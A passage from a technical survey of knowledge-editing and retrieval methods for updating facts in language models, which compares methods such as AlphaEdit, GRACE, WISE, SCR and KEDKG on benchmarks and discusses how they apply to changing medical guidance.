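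The low portability is a more serious problem. After AlphaEdit, Llama 3.1 could repeat 69.5% of the new facts but correctly answered only 8.6% of the questions that required using them. Part of the cause is damage to the model itself, since the edited model was worse at using the facts even when they were in its prompt. When Ren and colleagues added SCR's retrieval to the model they had edited with AlphaEdit, reliability was 81.9%, almost as high as for SCR alone, but portability was only 26.8%, compared with 46.4% for SCR on the unedited model.

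SCR's advantage comes with slower answers. With 1,000 stored facts, it took 1.75 seconds to answer, compared with 0.83 for AlphaEdit. But AlphaEdit needed about 14 seconds for each edit, while adding a fact to SCR's store took practically no time.

### Edited models that reason

The reasoning model's problem with AlphaEdit is not a general loss of reasoning. After 100 edits, the model's average score on five sets of mathematics problems was 53.1%, compared with 53.5% before editing. With ROME, the score was zero.

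The model's written reasoning shows how it gets edited facts wrong. One edit made Dagobert, a Frankish king, the father of Eteocles, a figure from Greek myth. When asked who the father was, the model first wrote "Dagobert?", then expressed doubt and answered Clovis I, another Frankish king. Neither the edit nor Greek mythology supports that answer. Another edit placed the star Tau Herculis in an invented constellation called "Hornax". The model treated Hornax as the star's name and gave the original answer, Hercules.

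In both cases the edit changed the model's first answer but not the knowledge it used to check that answer. We would expect this if the old fact remains in the weights and the edit only overrides it. Ye and colleagues found that written reasoning often helps a model use an edited fact, so reasoning can either reinforce or undermine an edit. The false facts in these tests make rejection more likely because they conflict with almost everything else the model has learned. A true correction might fit better, but a change in treatment guidance can also contradict years of text in the training data. The model could then start with the new recommendation and reason its way back to the old one.

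### Real changes and later fine-tuning

*WikiBigEdit* (2025) tests updates using real changes to Wikidata instead of made-up facts, with more than 500,000 question-answer pairs built from those changes. This is closer to keeping a model up to date with a knowledge graph. Specialised editing methods performed poorly at this scale. Retrieval did better, as did continued fine-tuning with LoRA when the researchers averaged the new weights with earlier ones. Artificial facts therefore don't fully explain the poor results in long sequences of edits.

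An edited model may also need fine-tuning, for example for a new task or a different style of answer. *Quantifying Edits Decay in Fine-tuned LLMs* (2025) tested whether edits made with MEMIT and AlphaEdit survive fine-tuning. Many did not, and AlphaEdit's edits were lost more often than MEMIT's. Freezing the edited layers and training only the others destroyed more edits than training the whole model. In the key-value picture, this may be because an edit works only if the subject still produces the key that the editor used, and training the earlier layers changes that key. After any fine-tuning, a hospital would therefore have to test its edits again and reapply any that were lost.

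## Can the knowledge graph itself prevent wrong edits?

The editing methods described so far take one triple from the graph and ignore the facts around it, which contain much of the information needed to avoid wrong edits. Researchers have used these surrounding facts to identify what else follows from an edit, to catch contradictions before an edit reaches the model, and to generate test questions.

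### Supplying the consequences

If LeBron James moves from the Miami Heat to the Los Angeles Lakers, he also starts working in Los Angeles, but ROME writes only the first fact into the model. *Knowledge Graph Enhanced Large Language Model Editing* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduces GLAME to include such consequences. GLAME looks up the new object, the Lakers, in an external graph and collects its neighbours and their neighbours. It also runs the name of each entity and relation through the language model and takes a vector for it from an early layer.

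A graph neural network then combines these vectors. In each round, it updates the vector $z_s$ of a node $s$ from the nodes $o$ linked to it and the relations $r$ that link them:

$$z_s \leftarrow \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_{o}M_1(z_o+z_r)+M_2z_s\Big),$$

where $M_1$ and $M_2$ are trainable matrices and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. After two rounds, the vector for LeBron James contains information from up to two links away. GLAME adds this vector to the layer's current output for the subject, uses the sum as the new value $v^*$, and writes it with ROME's formula.

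However, the graph network uses the same training loss as ROME, which rewards the answer "Lakers" but has no term for "Los Angeles". The neighbouring facts influence the new value, but training doesn't test whether the model infers "Los Angeles".

The gain was small. Zhang and colleagues also tried writing the additional facts directly into the model, which made things much worse. The table shows their results for GPT-J.

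| Method | Prefers the new answer | Correct on questions that need a further step |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 16.3% | 11.4% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 29.7% |
| ROME, with the extra facts written in | 68.9% | 13.7% |
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 29.8% |
| MEMIT, with the extra facts written in | 53.8% | 8.6% |
| GLAME | 100.0% | 33.0% |

In the direct approach, the extra facts were chains that all started from the edited subject, so they competed for the same key, which is probably why the approach failed. GLAME avoids this by combining everything into a single value. It worked best with facts up to two links away, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that more distant ones add noise. These results are now of historical interest, since they come from old, small models and the first column uses CounterFact's lenient score.

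In *Knowledge Graph-Driven Memory Editing with Directional Interventions*, Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025) found two faults in GLAME. It changes only one layer, so it works poorly on large batches of edits. It also adds vectors of unusual length, which can make the model repeat a word endlessly. Their method, KGMET, takes only the direction from the graph vector and learns the length separately. It also spreads the edit over several layers, as MEMIT does, and limits it to little-used directions, as AlphaEdit does.

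They tested Llama 3 8B on MQuAKE's chains of two to four facts.

| Method | Two facts | Three facts | Four facts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 22.3% | 21.8% | 20.3% | 21.5% |
| AlphaEdit | 33.4% | 31.5% | 22.8% | 29.3% |
| GLAME | 40.3% | 44.0% | 42.1% | 42.1% |
| KGMET | 44.2% | 44.8% | 66.2% | 51.7% |

KGMET's average is almost 10 points above GLAME's, but more than four fifths of that lead comes from the four-fact questions. Strangely, these questions were the easiest, although they have the longest chains. On GPT-J they were the hardest, at 26% compared with 48% for two-fact questions. The scoring also seems lenient, because the unedited model answers a fifth of the questions correctly without having seen the new facts.

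Removing the graph from KGMET lowered its CounterFact score on similar subjects from 76.5% to 65.4%, but slightly raised its success on rewordings, from 92.1% to 94.2%. So the graph helped to keep the edit from affecting similar subjects, but slightly reduced generalisation.

### Checking an edit before writing it

*OneEdit* keeps a knowledge graph and a language model consistent by updating both whenever someone enters a fact. In one of its examples, Ivana Trump has divorced Donald Trump and later married Riccardo Mazzucchelli, but the graph still contains her marriage to Donald Trump.

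1. The user types that Ivana Trump's husband is Riccardo Mazzucchelli. A small language model converts the sentence into the triple (Ivana Trump, husband, Riccardo Mazzucchelli).
2. The program searches the graph for a triple with the same subject and relation but a different object. It finds (Ivana Trump, husband, Donald Trump), which it added automatically when someone entered the reverse, (Donald Trump, wife, Ivana Trump).
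3. It rolls back the old fact by subtracting the stored weight change that wrote it, and deletes the old triple from the graph.
4. It adds the new triple and its reverse, (Riccardo Mazzucchelli, wife, Ivana Trump), to the graph and writes both into the model.
5. It also writes in some neighbouring triples and any that follow from the graph's rules. The main tests used eight such additions.

The old reverse triple, which still records Ivana as Donald Trump's wife, must also be removed. The published pseudocode doesn't list this removal as a separate step, though the worked example assumes it.

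The researchers tested this in 2024 with deliberately false facts about American politicians. These are the results for GPT-J.

| Method | New fact | Unrelated facts | Reversed fact | One further step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 100.0% | 99.7% | 58.1% | 40.2% |
| OneEdit with MEMIT | 99.5% | 94.7% | 95.7% | 71.3% |
| GRACE | 100.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| OneEdit with GRACE | 95.1% | 100.0% | 95.0% | 92.8% |

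These results are also dated, but they show an improvement that comes from the graph rather than from better reasoning by the model. GRACE, which stores edits in an added memory, doesn't generalise at all by itself. It answers reversed questions here because the program enters the reversed facts as separate edits. This approach works only for consequences that the graph can derive, and the researchers built their test questions from the same graph. With only a few added triples, OneEdit did worse than plain MEMIT or GRACE on questions needing a further step, perhaps because errors in converting sentences to triples outweighed the benefit.

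Rollback is most useful when people keep changing the same fact. After three successive changes, plain MEMIT left 33% of unrelated answers intact, compared with 98% for OneEdit with MEMIT. But OneEdit gave the latest answer 83% of the time, compared with 99% for plain MEMIT.

Rollback is also less clean than it sounds. Suppose edit A adds $\Delta_A$ to the weights, edit B then adds $\Delta_B$, and the program later subtracts $\Delta_A$. The weights are now $W+\Delta_B$, but the editor calculated $\Delta_B$ for a layer that already contained $\Delta_A$. The key $k_B$ therefore returns

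$$(W+\Delta_B)\,k_B = v_B-\Delta_A k_B$$

instead of $v_B$. If the two keys have length one and overlap by 0.1, B's output is off by a tenth of A's correction. One such error is harmless, but many could add up. Starting again from the original weights and applying the whole corrected list avoids the problem.

The program can subtract only changes it has stored. If a model learned in its original training that FULV and IFL give equal survival, the program has no stored change to remove, and the editor can only overwrite the old answer.

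### Generating tests

A graph also lets researchers test many more consequences of an edit than they could write by hand. In *UniEdit*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) built 311,000 test records from Wikidata across 25 subject areas. Each record has a fact to write into the model, a question whose answer should depend on that fact, and a question whose answer it should not affect.

Their program starts from the edited triple and follows links in the graph to form a chain. The question tests generalisation if the chain contains the whole triple, and locality if it contains only part or none of it. For an edit to someone's birthplace, "In which country was this person born?" requires the new fact, while "Who is this person's mother?" shares only the subject. The program can make a question harder in several ways at once, for example by reversing a relation, adding a step and using an alias.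 A language model then turns the chain into ordinary text.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B include IKE, a method that places the new fact in the prompt along with worked examples.

| Method | New fact | Questions that depend on it | Unrelated questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 43.7% | 51.8% | 100.0% |
| ROME | 75.8% | 51.4% | 95.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 84.1% | 55.1% | 98.7% |
| Fine-tuning | 100.0% | 69.0% | 93.5% |
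| IKE | 93.5% | 89.5% | 80.8% |

The unedited row is the baseline for this table because the facts are real and the model already knew some of them, so a score of 51% does not show that an edit partly worked. On questions that depend on the new fact, ROME did no better than making no edit, and AlphaEdit gained only about three points. Chen and colleagues also found that all the methods generalised better in the natural sciences and humanities than in the social and applied sciences. They suspect that the models' training text covers the first two better.

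Luo, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *KnowledgeSmith*, asked whether an updated fact's level in a hierarchy matters. GPT-4o generated a graph for each of four subjects (biology, economics, history and physics) and sorted its contents into broad root concepts, intermediate topics and specific leaves. The researchers then updated facts at each level in 13 models with 1 billion to 123 billion weights, using 1 to 10,000 training examples. They compared AlphaEdit with ReLearn, an unlearning method designed to make a model forget. Multiple-choice questions tested each fact directly, in reverse, through a further step, against a rival answer, against contradictory claims and within a longer context.

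Updates to leaves could reach nearly perfect accuracy with few examples, while updates to root concepts levelled off at a lower accuracy. History was the hardest subject to update. On open-ended questions, 35% of the observed AlphaEdit failures involved unwanted changes to related facts, and 30% involved contradictions. For unlearning, these problems made up smaller shares of the failures (15% and 12%), but the old fact remained in place more often (35%, compared with 20% for AlphaEdit).

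The claims about how edits spread are much weaker. The introduction places most of the unwanted spread at higher levels of the hierarchy, but the results section places it at lower levels. For editing, Luo and colleagues use the share of wrong answers to multi-step questions to measure excessive spread, but an edit that never reached the related facts would produce wrong answers too. The levels are also inconsistent, since the question of when scientists discovered the double helix appears as both a root and a leaf.

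Another problem is that AlphaEdit did no better than guessing in a comparison with LoRA. After ten training examples, it scored 25% on questions with four options, and LoRA scored 16.7%. The design is promising, but a hospital couldn't use these results to decide which kinds of medical fact are safest to edit.

### What a triple leaves out

A graph can check only what its triples record. For example, an invented clinical recommendation might read, "From June 2026, offer drug A, 10 mg once daily, instead of drug B to adults with condition C and normal kidney function. Weak recommendation, based on one small trial." The obvious triple, (condition C, treated by, drug A), leaves out nearly everything a doctor would need, including the dose, the kidney function requirement and the strength of the evidence.

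| Missing detail | Mistake the edited model could make |
|---|---|
| Start date | It judges a treatment decision from 2024 by the new advice |
| Dose | It guesses a dose, or gives the dose of drug B |
| Patient group | It suggests drug A for a child or a patient with kidney failure |
| Comparison with drug B | It goes on recommending drug B as well |
| Strength of evidence | It presents drug A as the established treatment |

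Turning the triple into text can remove still more information. *Can We Edit LLMs for Long-Tail Biomedical Knowledge?* (Yi, Lever and colleagues, 2025) used templates that turn (Diabetes, treated by, Insulin) into "What is Diabetes treated by?", with the answer "Insulin". The question doesn't distinguish type 1 from type 2 diabetes, and it implies there is only one answer.

A triple can also lose the direction of a relationship. Another of their examples, (hypertension, associated with, heart disease), has a subject and an object, but "associated with" doesn't indicate which condition leads to the other.

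The graph can store the missing details if the recommendation has its own node, as the comparison between FULV and IFL does, with separate links for dose, date, patient group and evidence. Getting these details into the model's weights is harder. ROME computes its key at the last token of the subject's name, and in a model that reads from left to right, the vector at that token can't depend on later words. "What treats condition C in an adult?" and "What treats condition C in a patient with kidney failure?" produce the same key, so the edited layer returns the same value at that token. Putting the patient group before the condition helps little, because ROME averages the key over random opening texts.

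Later layers still process the rest of the question, so the model might correct itself, but the edit makes drug A a more likely answer in both cases. An editor could instead put the conditions in the answer, as in "drug A, 10 mg once daily, if kidney function is normal". The model might then state the condition correctly but still fail to apply it to a patient with kidney failure.

### Relations with several correct answers

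When a disease gains a new treatment, adding an edge to the knowledge graph doesn't change the edges for its other treatments. The standard edit to a language model, however, replaces one object with another.

The loss has the same bias. Suppose a disease has four treatments, the model gives each a probability of 0.25, and an editor adds a fifth. The loss $-\log p(\text{fifth})$ is lowest when the fifth has probability 1 and the others have 0. If training stops at 0.96, the four older treatments have about 0.01 each, though the facts about them haven't changed. Averaging the loss over all five treatments would move the minimum to 0.2 each, so writing the whole list is safer.

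OneEdit's conflict rule treats any second object for the same subject and relation as a contradiction. If the graph contains (diabetes, treated by, insulin) and someone adds (diabetes, treated by, metformin), the rule as published deletes insulin from the graph and rolls back any edit that wrote it. A medical version would need to specify which relations allow only one object and whether each change adds a fact or replaces one.

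Yi and colleagues measured how much this matters for rare facts. They took triples from SNOMED CT, a large graph of clinical terms, and classed a fact as rare if fewer than ten documents in PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, mentioned both its subject and its object. About four fifths of the 28,375 test triples were rare, and 90.4% of the rare ones belonged to relations with several objects.

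BioMedLM, a model trained mainly on PubMed, answered rare facts correctly 23% less often than the most common ones. After ROME edits, it did much better on rare facts but still answered them correctly 16% less often than the most common ones. It repeated the edited fact about equally well in both groups (98.0% and 98.7%), but did worse on rewordings of rare facts (68.4%) than on rewordings of common ones (72.5%).

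Whether a fact has several correct objects seems to matter more than how rare it is. On facts with only one correct object, the unedited models did about equally well regardless of rarity. Among rare facts, BioMedLM's accuracy was 42% higher for single-object facts than for multi-object facts before editing, and 16% higher after ROME edits.

The scoring probably exaggerates the first of these gaps. An answer counts as correct only if it matches the object of the test question's own triple. If a disease has four treatments in the graph and a model always names the same one, every answer is true but only one of the four is scored as correct. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a mismatch is more likely when a question has several correct answers. The scoring explains less of the gap after editing, when the expected answer is the one the edit wrote, though the model may still give one of the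 other true answers instead.

The study doesn't report whether the model could still name the other correct objects after the edit. For a patient, that could matter more than whether the model names the new object. Chen and colleagues test for this kind of forgetting, so a hospital could generate similar questions from its own graph.

### Errors and gaps in the graph

An editor writes a false triple into a model as faithfully as a true one. Zhang and colleagues print an example record from a test set that changes the musician Spike Hughes's mother tongue from London to Philadelphia. The record's question is about the city he comes from, so the relation has the wrong label. A simple rule that a mother tongue must be a language would catch this error.

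Such rules can't catch a false triple that fits the rest of the graph. The trials don't support the record that FULV is inferior to IFL, but it has the right kind of subject, relation and object. So does its reverse, that IFL is superior to FULV. OneEdit would find no contradiction between them and would write both into the model, along with anything else the rules derive from them. The error would therefore spread through the same process that makes a true update more complete.

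Tests from the same graph don't help, because they would mark "inferior" as correct. KnowledgeSmith has a similar weakness. The researchers validated their questions against a graph that GPT-4o generated, though they also made some manual checks. To find errors in the graph, a hospital would need some questions from an independent source, such as trial reports or clinicians who haven't seen the triples.

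Missing facts in a knowledge graph are harder to notice than wrong ones. If a graph lists no interaction between two drugs, they may not interact, or nobody may have entered the interaction. OneEdit can't add a consequence that depends on a missing link, and Zhang and colleagues warn that GLAME may perform worse when related facts are scarce. Rare diseases are likely to have the fewest links, so the graph may help least with the facts on which models are least accurate.

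## Does keeping new facts outside the weights avoid the damage?

If the original weights never change, a model can't lose what they hold. Several methods therefore store new facts outside the weights. Each needs a rule for when to use a stored fact, and many of their errors come from this rule. If it's too strict, the model misses reworded questions, and if it's too loose, new facts interfere with unrelated answers. Questions that need two facts are harder still, because they often don't name the subject of the edit.

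### Side memories: WISE and MEMOIR

WISE stays closest to the weights. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *WISE*, copy the second matrix $W$ of one feed-forward layer and train only the copy, $W'$, on the new facts. When a question arrives, a router calculates how far the copy would move the layer's output,

$$\lVert (W' - W)\,a \rVert,$$

where $a$ is the vector that enters the matrix. If this score is above a threshold, the layer uses $W'$, and otherwise it uses $W$. The threshold is the lowest score among the edits so far. Training also pushes the scores of edited questions up and those of unrelated questions down.

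The two-dimensional example shows how this routing can save an old fact. Suppose the copy contains the plain update for the new key $(0.8, 0.6)$, which destroyed the old fact with key $(1, 0)$. The new key scores 1.28 and the old one 1.02. With a threshold just below 1.28, the old question goes to the original matrix and gets its old answer. But a close rewording of the new question, with key $(0.6, 0.8)$, scores 1.23, so it also goes to the original matrix and doesn't get the edited answer. A threshold of 1.2 would handle all three correctly. But if a later edit scores only 1.0, the threshold drops to 1.0, and the old question could go to the copy and get the wrong answer.

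After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Llama 2 7B, WISE gave the new answer to 77% of the edited questions and 72% of their rewordings, and its answers to unrelated questions stayed the same. The average across these three measures was 83%. After 3,000 edits, a version with several side memories averaged 73%. It would have averaged 82% with perfect routing, so routing errors explain most of the decline.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, start with an empty side matrix $W_m$ and let each edit change only some of its columns. The layer's output becomes

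$$W a + W_m (M \odot a),$$

where the mask $M$ keeps some entries of $a$ and sets the rest to zero. To choose the mask, the program averages the activations over the question, finds the 4,096 largest of 14,336 entries, and shuffles their positions in a fixed way. The shuffle keeps edits from piling up on the strongest features. Similar questions still get similar masks, so the program can compare a new question's mask with the stored mask of every edit. If the best match is close enough, the layer uses that edit's mask. Otherwise it switches the side matrix off. Without this matching step, the score on rewordings fell from 85% to 77%, and the score on unrelated questions fell from 100% to 68%.

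The masks reduce interference between edits but don't remove it. Two random masks of this size would share about 29% of their columns, so after 1,000 edits a typical column would have changed about 286 times. This may explain why MEMOIR's performance still declines slowly. The table shows its results on ZsRE with Llama 3 8B.

| Method | New fact, 1,000 edits | New fact, 15,000 edits | Rewording, 1,000 edits | Rewording, 15,000 edits | Unrelated, 15,000 edits |
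|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 84% | 2% | 77% | 2% | 0% |
| GRACE | 100% | 99% | 37% | 28% | 100% |
| WISE | 66% | 43% | 64% | 41% | 100% |
| MEMOIR | 94% | 87% | 85% | 78% | 98% |

These scores come from the standard test, which is easy to score on. Llama 2 gets 36% without any edits, so GRACE's scores on rewordings may be no better than an unedited model's.

The same rule applies to a question that needs two facts. "Does the better of FULV and IFL contain irinotecan?" may activate the layer differently from the edited question, and if the match is too weak, the model answers from its old knowledge. On Cohen and colleagues' benchmark for ripple effects, MEMOIR did better on multi-step questions than the other editors in the comparison.

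### GRACE and its radius

GRACE (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022, *Aging with GRACE*) attaches a list of entries to one layer instead of training a matrix. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the vector that entered the layer when the model processed the question used for the edit, and the value is a replacement output, which the program finds by gradient descent. For a new question, the program finds the nearest key. If the distance is less than that key's radius, the stored value replaces the layer's output at the last token of the question. Otherwise the layer works as before.

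A larger radius covers more rewordings but also more questions that the edit shouldn't affect. Suppose an entry makes the model answer "inferior" when someone asks how FULV compares with IFL. A rewording lies at distance 5 from the key, while the reversed question, how IFL compares with FULV, lies at distance 3 because it uses nearly the same words. Any radius large enough to cover the rewording therefore also covers the reversed question, and the model wrongly answers "inferior" to it.

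| Radius | Rewording (distance 5) | Reversed question (distance 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Missed | Unaffected, so it keeps its old answer |
| 4 | Missed | Captured, and wrongly answered "inferior" |
| 6 | Captured | Captured, and wrongly answered "inferior" |

No radius works for both questions. An editor could add the reversed question as a second entry with the answer "superior". When two nearby entries have different answers, GRACE sets both radii to half the distance between them, here 1.5. Both stored questions then get the right answer, but the rewording is even further outside the radius.

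Hartvigsen and colleagues found some generalisation. On a small T5 model with 60 million weights, GRACE needed only 137 entries for 1,000 edits. However, those edits included five wordings of each question, so many could share an entry. In later tests on larger models that write from left to right, GRACE generalised much less well. He, Song and Sun (2025) found in *Knowledge Updating?* that most rewordings fell outside the default radius, and that raising it to 15 helped very little. The WISE researchers suspect that the vector at a single token is a poor measure of whether two questions mean the same thing.

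GRACE doesn't update other answers that follow from an edit either. In an example from Hartvigsen and colleagues, an edit changes the latest pandemic in the United States from swine flu to COVID, but the model's answer about the second-to-last pandemic doesn't change to swine flu, as it should.

An editor can read GRACE's list and delete an entry. This is cleaner than subtracting an old weight change, which can leave errors in later edits. But deleting an entry doesn't automatically restore a neighbour's radius if GRACE had shrunk it.

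### A second model

SERAC uses a smaller, separate model to handle new facts. A classifier judges whether a question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, the smaller model answers; otherwise, the original model does. Answers to unrelated questions therefore don't change as long as the classifier is right.

A reworded question gets the edited answer only if the classifier matches it to the edit and the small second model understands it. WISE argues that a small model can't generalise as well as the original. Questions that combine the edit with another fact should suffer most, because the small model has to know that other fact too. If the classifier sends the question to the original model instead, that model knows the other fact but not the edit.

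We can learn little about SERAC itself from the available test results, because they come from DEFER, a simplified version by Hartvigsen and colleagues that replaces SERAC's second model with a one-layer network. After 1,000 ZsRE edits to Mistral 7B, DEFER scored 2% on the new facts in the WISE tests and 40% in the MEMOIR tests. The unedited model scores 39%, and DEFER left every unrelated answer unchanged in the MEMOIR tests. The MEMOIR results would look much the same if DEFER had stopped using its stored edits.

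### Facts in the prompt

IKE and SCR put the new fact into the prompt as text. IKE also adds worked examples of how to use such a fact. In the UniEdit tests, IKE did far better than weight editing on questions that depended on a new fact, but worse on unrelated questions. A fact in the prompt can distract the model from a question about something else.

SCR (selective contextual reasoning) tries to prevent this by checking relevance first.

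1. A retriever, a small model that turns texts into vectors, finds the stored facts most similar to the question.
2. The language model reads these candidates and either picks the one that best matches the question or replies that none is relevant.
3. If it picked a fact, the model answers with that fact in the prompt. If not, it sees only the question.

The second step matters because similarity alone is misleading. He, Song and Sun found that questions about a different property of an edited subject looked very similar to the stored fact. For example, a question about Leonardo DiCaprio's mother should not retrieve an edit to his citizenship.

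They compared three of these methods on 839 false facts about popular subjects and let the models answer freely. An answer counted as correct if the expected words appeared within the first 30 tokens. The table shows the results for Mistral 7B. The score on other questions is the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct.

| Method | New fact | Rewording | Other questions | Consequences |
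|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.1% | 0.1% | 100.0% | 6.9% |
| GRACE | 95.6% | 0.1% | 97.9% | 6.9% |
| WISE | 32.8% | 30.8% | 25.9% | 11.2% |
| SCR | 88.6% | 85.0% | 96.1% | 37.3% |

GRACE repeats the new fact when the question is identical to the one used in the edit, and is otherwise indistinguishable from the unedited model. This may also explain its score of only 1.2% in the Mirage study's realistic test, which put instructions before the question. The extra text could have moved the question's vector outside the radius. WISE's low score on other questions shows that its perfect score in the earlier table depended on easy questions. Many of the questions here are about the edited subject, and the router often sends them to the wrong memory.

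SCR does best overall. It far outperforms weight editing in long sequences of edits, again because the model itself stays intact. But it answers only about a third of the questions about the consequences of edits. This may be partly because it searches only once, using the original question, and passes a single fact to the model. One new fact is enough to answer a question about the currency of DiCaprio's country of citizenship if only his citizenship has changed. If the currency has changed too, the model needs two new facts but gets only one.

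### One medical graph, used in two ways

GraphRAG retrieves a connected piece of a knowledge graph instead of a single sentence, so it can supply several linked facts at once. In *Injecting Structured Biomedical Knowledge into Language Models*, Klila, Souihi and colleagues (2026) tested this with a graph of 3.4 million concepts and 34.2 million relations built from UMLS. They used the same graph for further training and for retrieval.

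For the training half of the study, the researchers turned the graph into about 100 million words of text containing names, synonyms, definitions and relations. They then continued training two older models, BERT and BioBERT, on that text. BioBERT had already been trained on a large collection of biomedical papers. For the retrieval half, they left Llama 3 8B unchanged. A search finds passages similar to the question, then the program follows their links through the graph and adds the resulting triples to the prompt.

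| Model | Use of the graph | PubMedQA, without | PubMedQA, with | BioASQ, without | BioASQ, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Further training | 50.7% | 53.0% | 66.6% | 71.6% |
| BioBERT | Further training | 52.8% | 54.2% | 79.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | Retrieval | 51.2% | 54.4% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

Both test sets contain biomedical questions with short answers such as yes or no. On four other language tasks, further training changed BERT's scores by less than one point. BioBERT gained two points at judging whether sentences have similar meanings and lost 0.7 points at extracting relations.

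These results slightly favour retrieval, which helped on both sets of questions, while further training made BioBERT worse on one of them. But the comparison is indirect because the two halves of the study used different models, and Llama 3 is much larger than BERT and works differently. The study didn't train Llama on the graph or give BERT the retrieved triples. The BioASQ test has only 140 questions, so Llama's gain of five points amounts to seven questions. Neither half of the study changed a fact that the model had already learned, so it can't show which approach is better for corrections.

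The sentence generated from the paper's sample triple also reverses the direction of the relation. The triple is (autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus, cause of, autoimmune diseases), which makes a rare neurological disorder the cause. The sentence reads "Autoimmune diseases cause of Autoimmune opsoclonus myoclonus", which makes the disorder the effect. This could be a slip in one example, but if it reflects how the program works, the trained models and the retrieval model received opposite claims about what causes what.

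The paper's main example of retrieval is also weaker than it looks. When asked whether ibudilast is effective for multiple sclerosis, Llama answered no without the graph and yes with it, and the test counts yes as correct. The retrieved path runs from ibudilast to a node called "CTRP Terminology" and then to multiple sclerosis. It shows only that both terms belong to the same vocabulary, which is no evidence that the drug works. The same kind of path would connect ibudilast to any other disease in that vocabulary. Klila and colleagues present the example as evidence that readers can inspect the model's reasons, which is true, but the reason here does not support the answer.

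GraphRAG should handle many rewordings well because the graph stores each concept with its synonyms. Unrelated questions are riskier, since Klila and colleagues describe no step like SCR's for leaving the graph out when nothing in it is relevant.

### A graph that changes with the facts

*Knowledge Editing with Dynamic Knowledge Graphs for Multi-Hop Question Answering* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents KEDKG, a method designed for questions that need several facts. It keeps the edits in a small, separate graph. A program extracts triples from each new statement and links the names to Wikidata entries, so that "U.S." and "United States" become the same node. If the graph already has a triple with the same subject and relation, the new one replaces it.

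KEDKG splits each question into steps before searching. In one example, the edited facts are that association football was created in Brazil and that Brazil is in Africa. The question is which continent the sport associated with Watford F.C. comes from.

1. A language model fine-tuned for this task splits the question in three: which sport Watford plays, which country that sport comes from, and which continent that country is in. The second and third questions have a blank where the previous answer will go.
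2. The graph has nothing about Watford, so the original model answers from memory that the sport is association football.
3. The graph gives Brazil as the country.
4. The graph gives Africa as the continent, which is the right answer under the edits.

At each step, one small classifier identifies the subject and another looks for a matching relation in the graph. If the second classifier's confidence is 0.5 or lower, the original model answers instead. The answer to an unrelated question should therefore stay the same, and a reworded question still retrieves the new fact if the classifiers recognise its subject and relation.

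KEDKG with Llama 2 7B answered 66.8% of one set of MQuAKE questions correctly when the graph held only the edits for one question at a time, 58.5% when it held the edits for 100 questions, and 48.3% when it held the edits for all 3,000. The score of MeLLo, an older method that stores edits as plain sentences, fell from 33.6% to 17.3%. Replacing KEDKG's relation classifier with a general measure of text similarity cut its score with one question's edits from 66.8% to 20.0%, so most of the benefit depends on finding the right relation. Using GPT-3.5 instead of Llama 2 hardly changed the results.

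The decline from 66.8% to 48.3% probably overstates how much a large graph reduces the search's accuracy. Some edits for different questions contradict each other, so when all the edits are in one graph, some expected answers can't be found. On a second set without such conflicts, accuracy fell only from 73.1% to 71.2%. However, Lu and colleagues trained KEDKG's components on other questions from the same benchmark, which may have given it an advantage over MeLLo.

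The replacement rule has the same flaw as OneEdit's. Adding metformin as a treatment for diabetes deletes insulin from the graph. The damage is smaller here because the original model's weights still encode insulin as a treatment, but the prompt would now direct the model to answer "metformin".

### What can still go wrong

The most common failure is that the right fact never reaches the model. In tests of WISE on Llama 2, only about 30% of tokens went to the correct memory. Text retrievers do better, and replacing one retriever with another changed SCR's average score by only two or three points. A missed fact is dangerous in medicine because the model then gives its old answer without warning the doctor that a newer one exists.

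The store also grows. GRACE adds two vectors and a radius for each entry, so 500 entries made the small T5 model about 1.3% larger. WISE with a single side memory adds 0.64% extra weights regardless of the number of edits, but the edits have to share that space. Facts stored as text take up very little room, but a larger store contains more similar facts for the retriever to confuse. Sarabadani and Tajvidiyan (2026), in *DYNA*, keep a graph of dated events beside an unchanged Llama 3 8B and limit its size by deleting old nodes and nodes with few links. Both rules would be risky in a hospital, because an old drug warning may still be valid and rare diseases tend to have few links.

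Answers also take longer, by an amount that depends on the method. WISE adds about 3% to the time for an answer, or 7% with several side memories after 3,000 edits. GRACE made the T5 model 1.32 times slower, and the slowdown stayed constant as the list grew. SCR runs the language model twice for each question, and KEDKG runs it once to split the question and again for each step.

Finally, a model may receive the right fact and still give the answer it learned in training. The evidence for this is indirect. On the same 839 false facts, SCR gave the new answer 92.4% of the time with Llama 3.1 8B but only 52.3% with Llama 2 7B. Both used the same retriever, so most of the gap probably comes from the language models. But Llama 2 could have either rejected the relevant fact in the second step or accepted it and then given its old answer, and He, Song and Sun don't separate these failures. In the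 tests by Cohen and colleagues, most failures with the new fact in the prompt were non-answers, which suggests that models don't usually give the old answer when shown a new fact.

A hospital could find out why the model gave an old answer by recording the facts included in each prompt. If the new fact was missing, the search needs fixing. If the new fact was there, the hospital needs clearer instructions or a different model.

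## What do language models do when medical knowledge changes?

A hospital that relies on a language model needs to know how soon the model's answers will go out of date and whether it will apply new guidance it receives, and researchers have measured both.

### How quickly medical guidance changes

*Strategies for monitoring and updating clinical practice guidelines* recounts a 2001 study by Shekelle and colleagues, which found that 13 of 17 clinical guidelines needed an update. The researchers estimated that 90% of guidelines were still valid after 3.6 years, but half were out of date after 5.8. *How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (2007) reports a similar figure for systematic reviews, which combine the results of the trials on a question. Among 100 reviews published from 1995 to 2005, later evidence that substantially changed a result or would affect doctors' decisions appeared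 after a median of 5.5 years. For 23% of the reviews it appeared within two years, and for 7% it already existed when the review was published.

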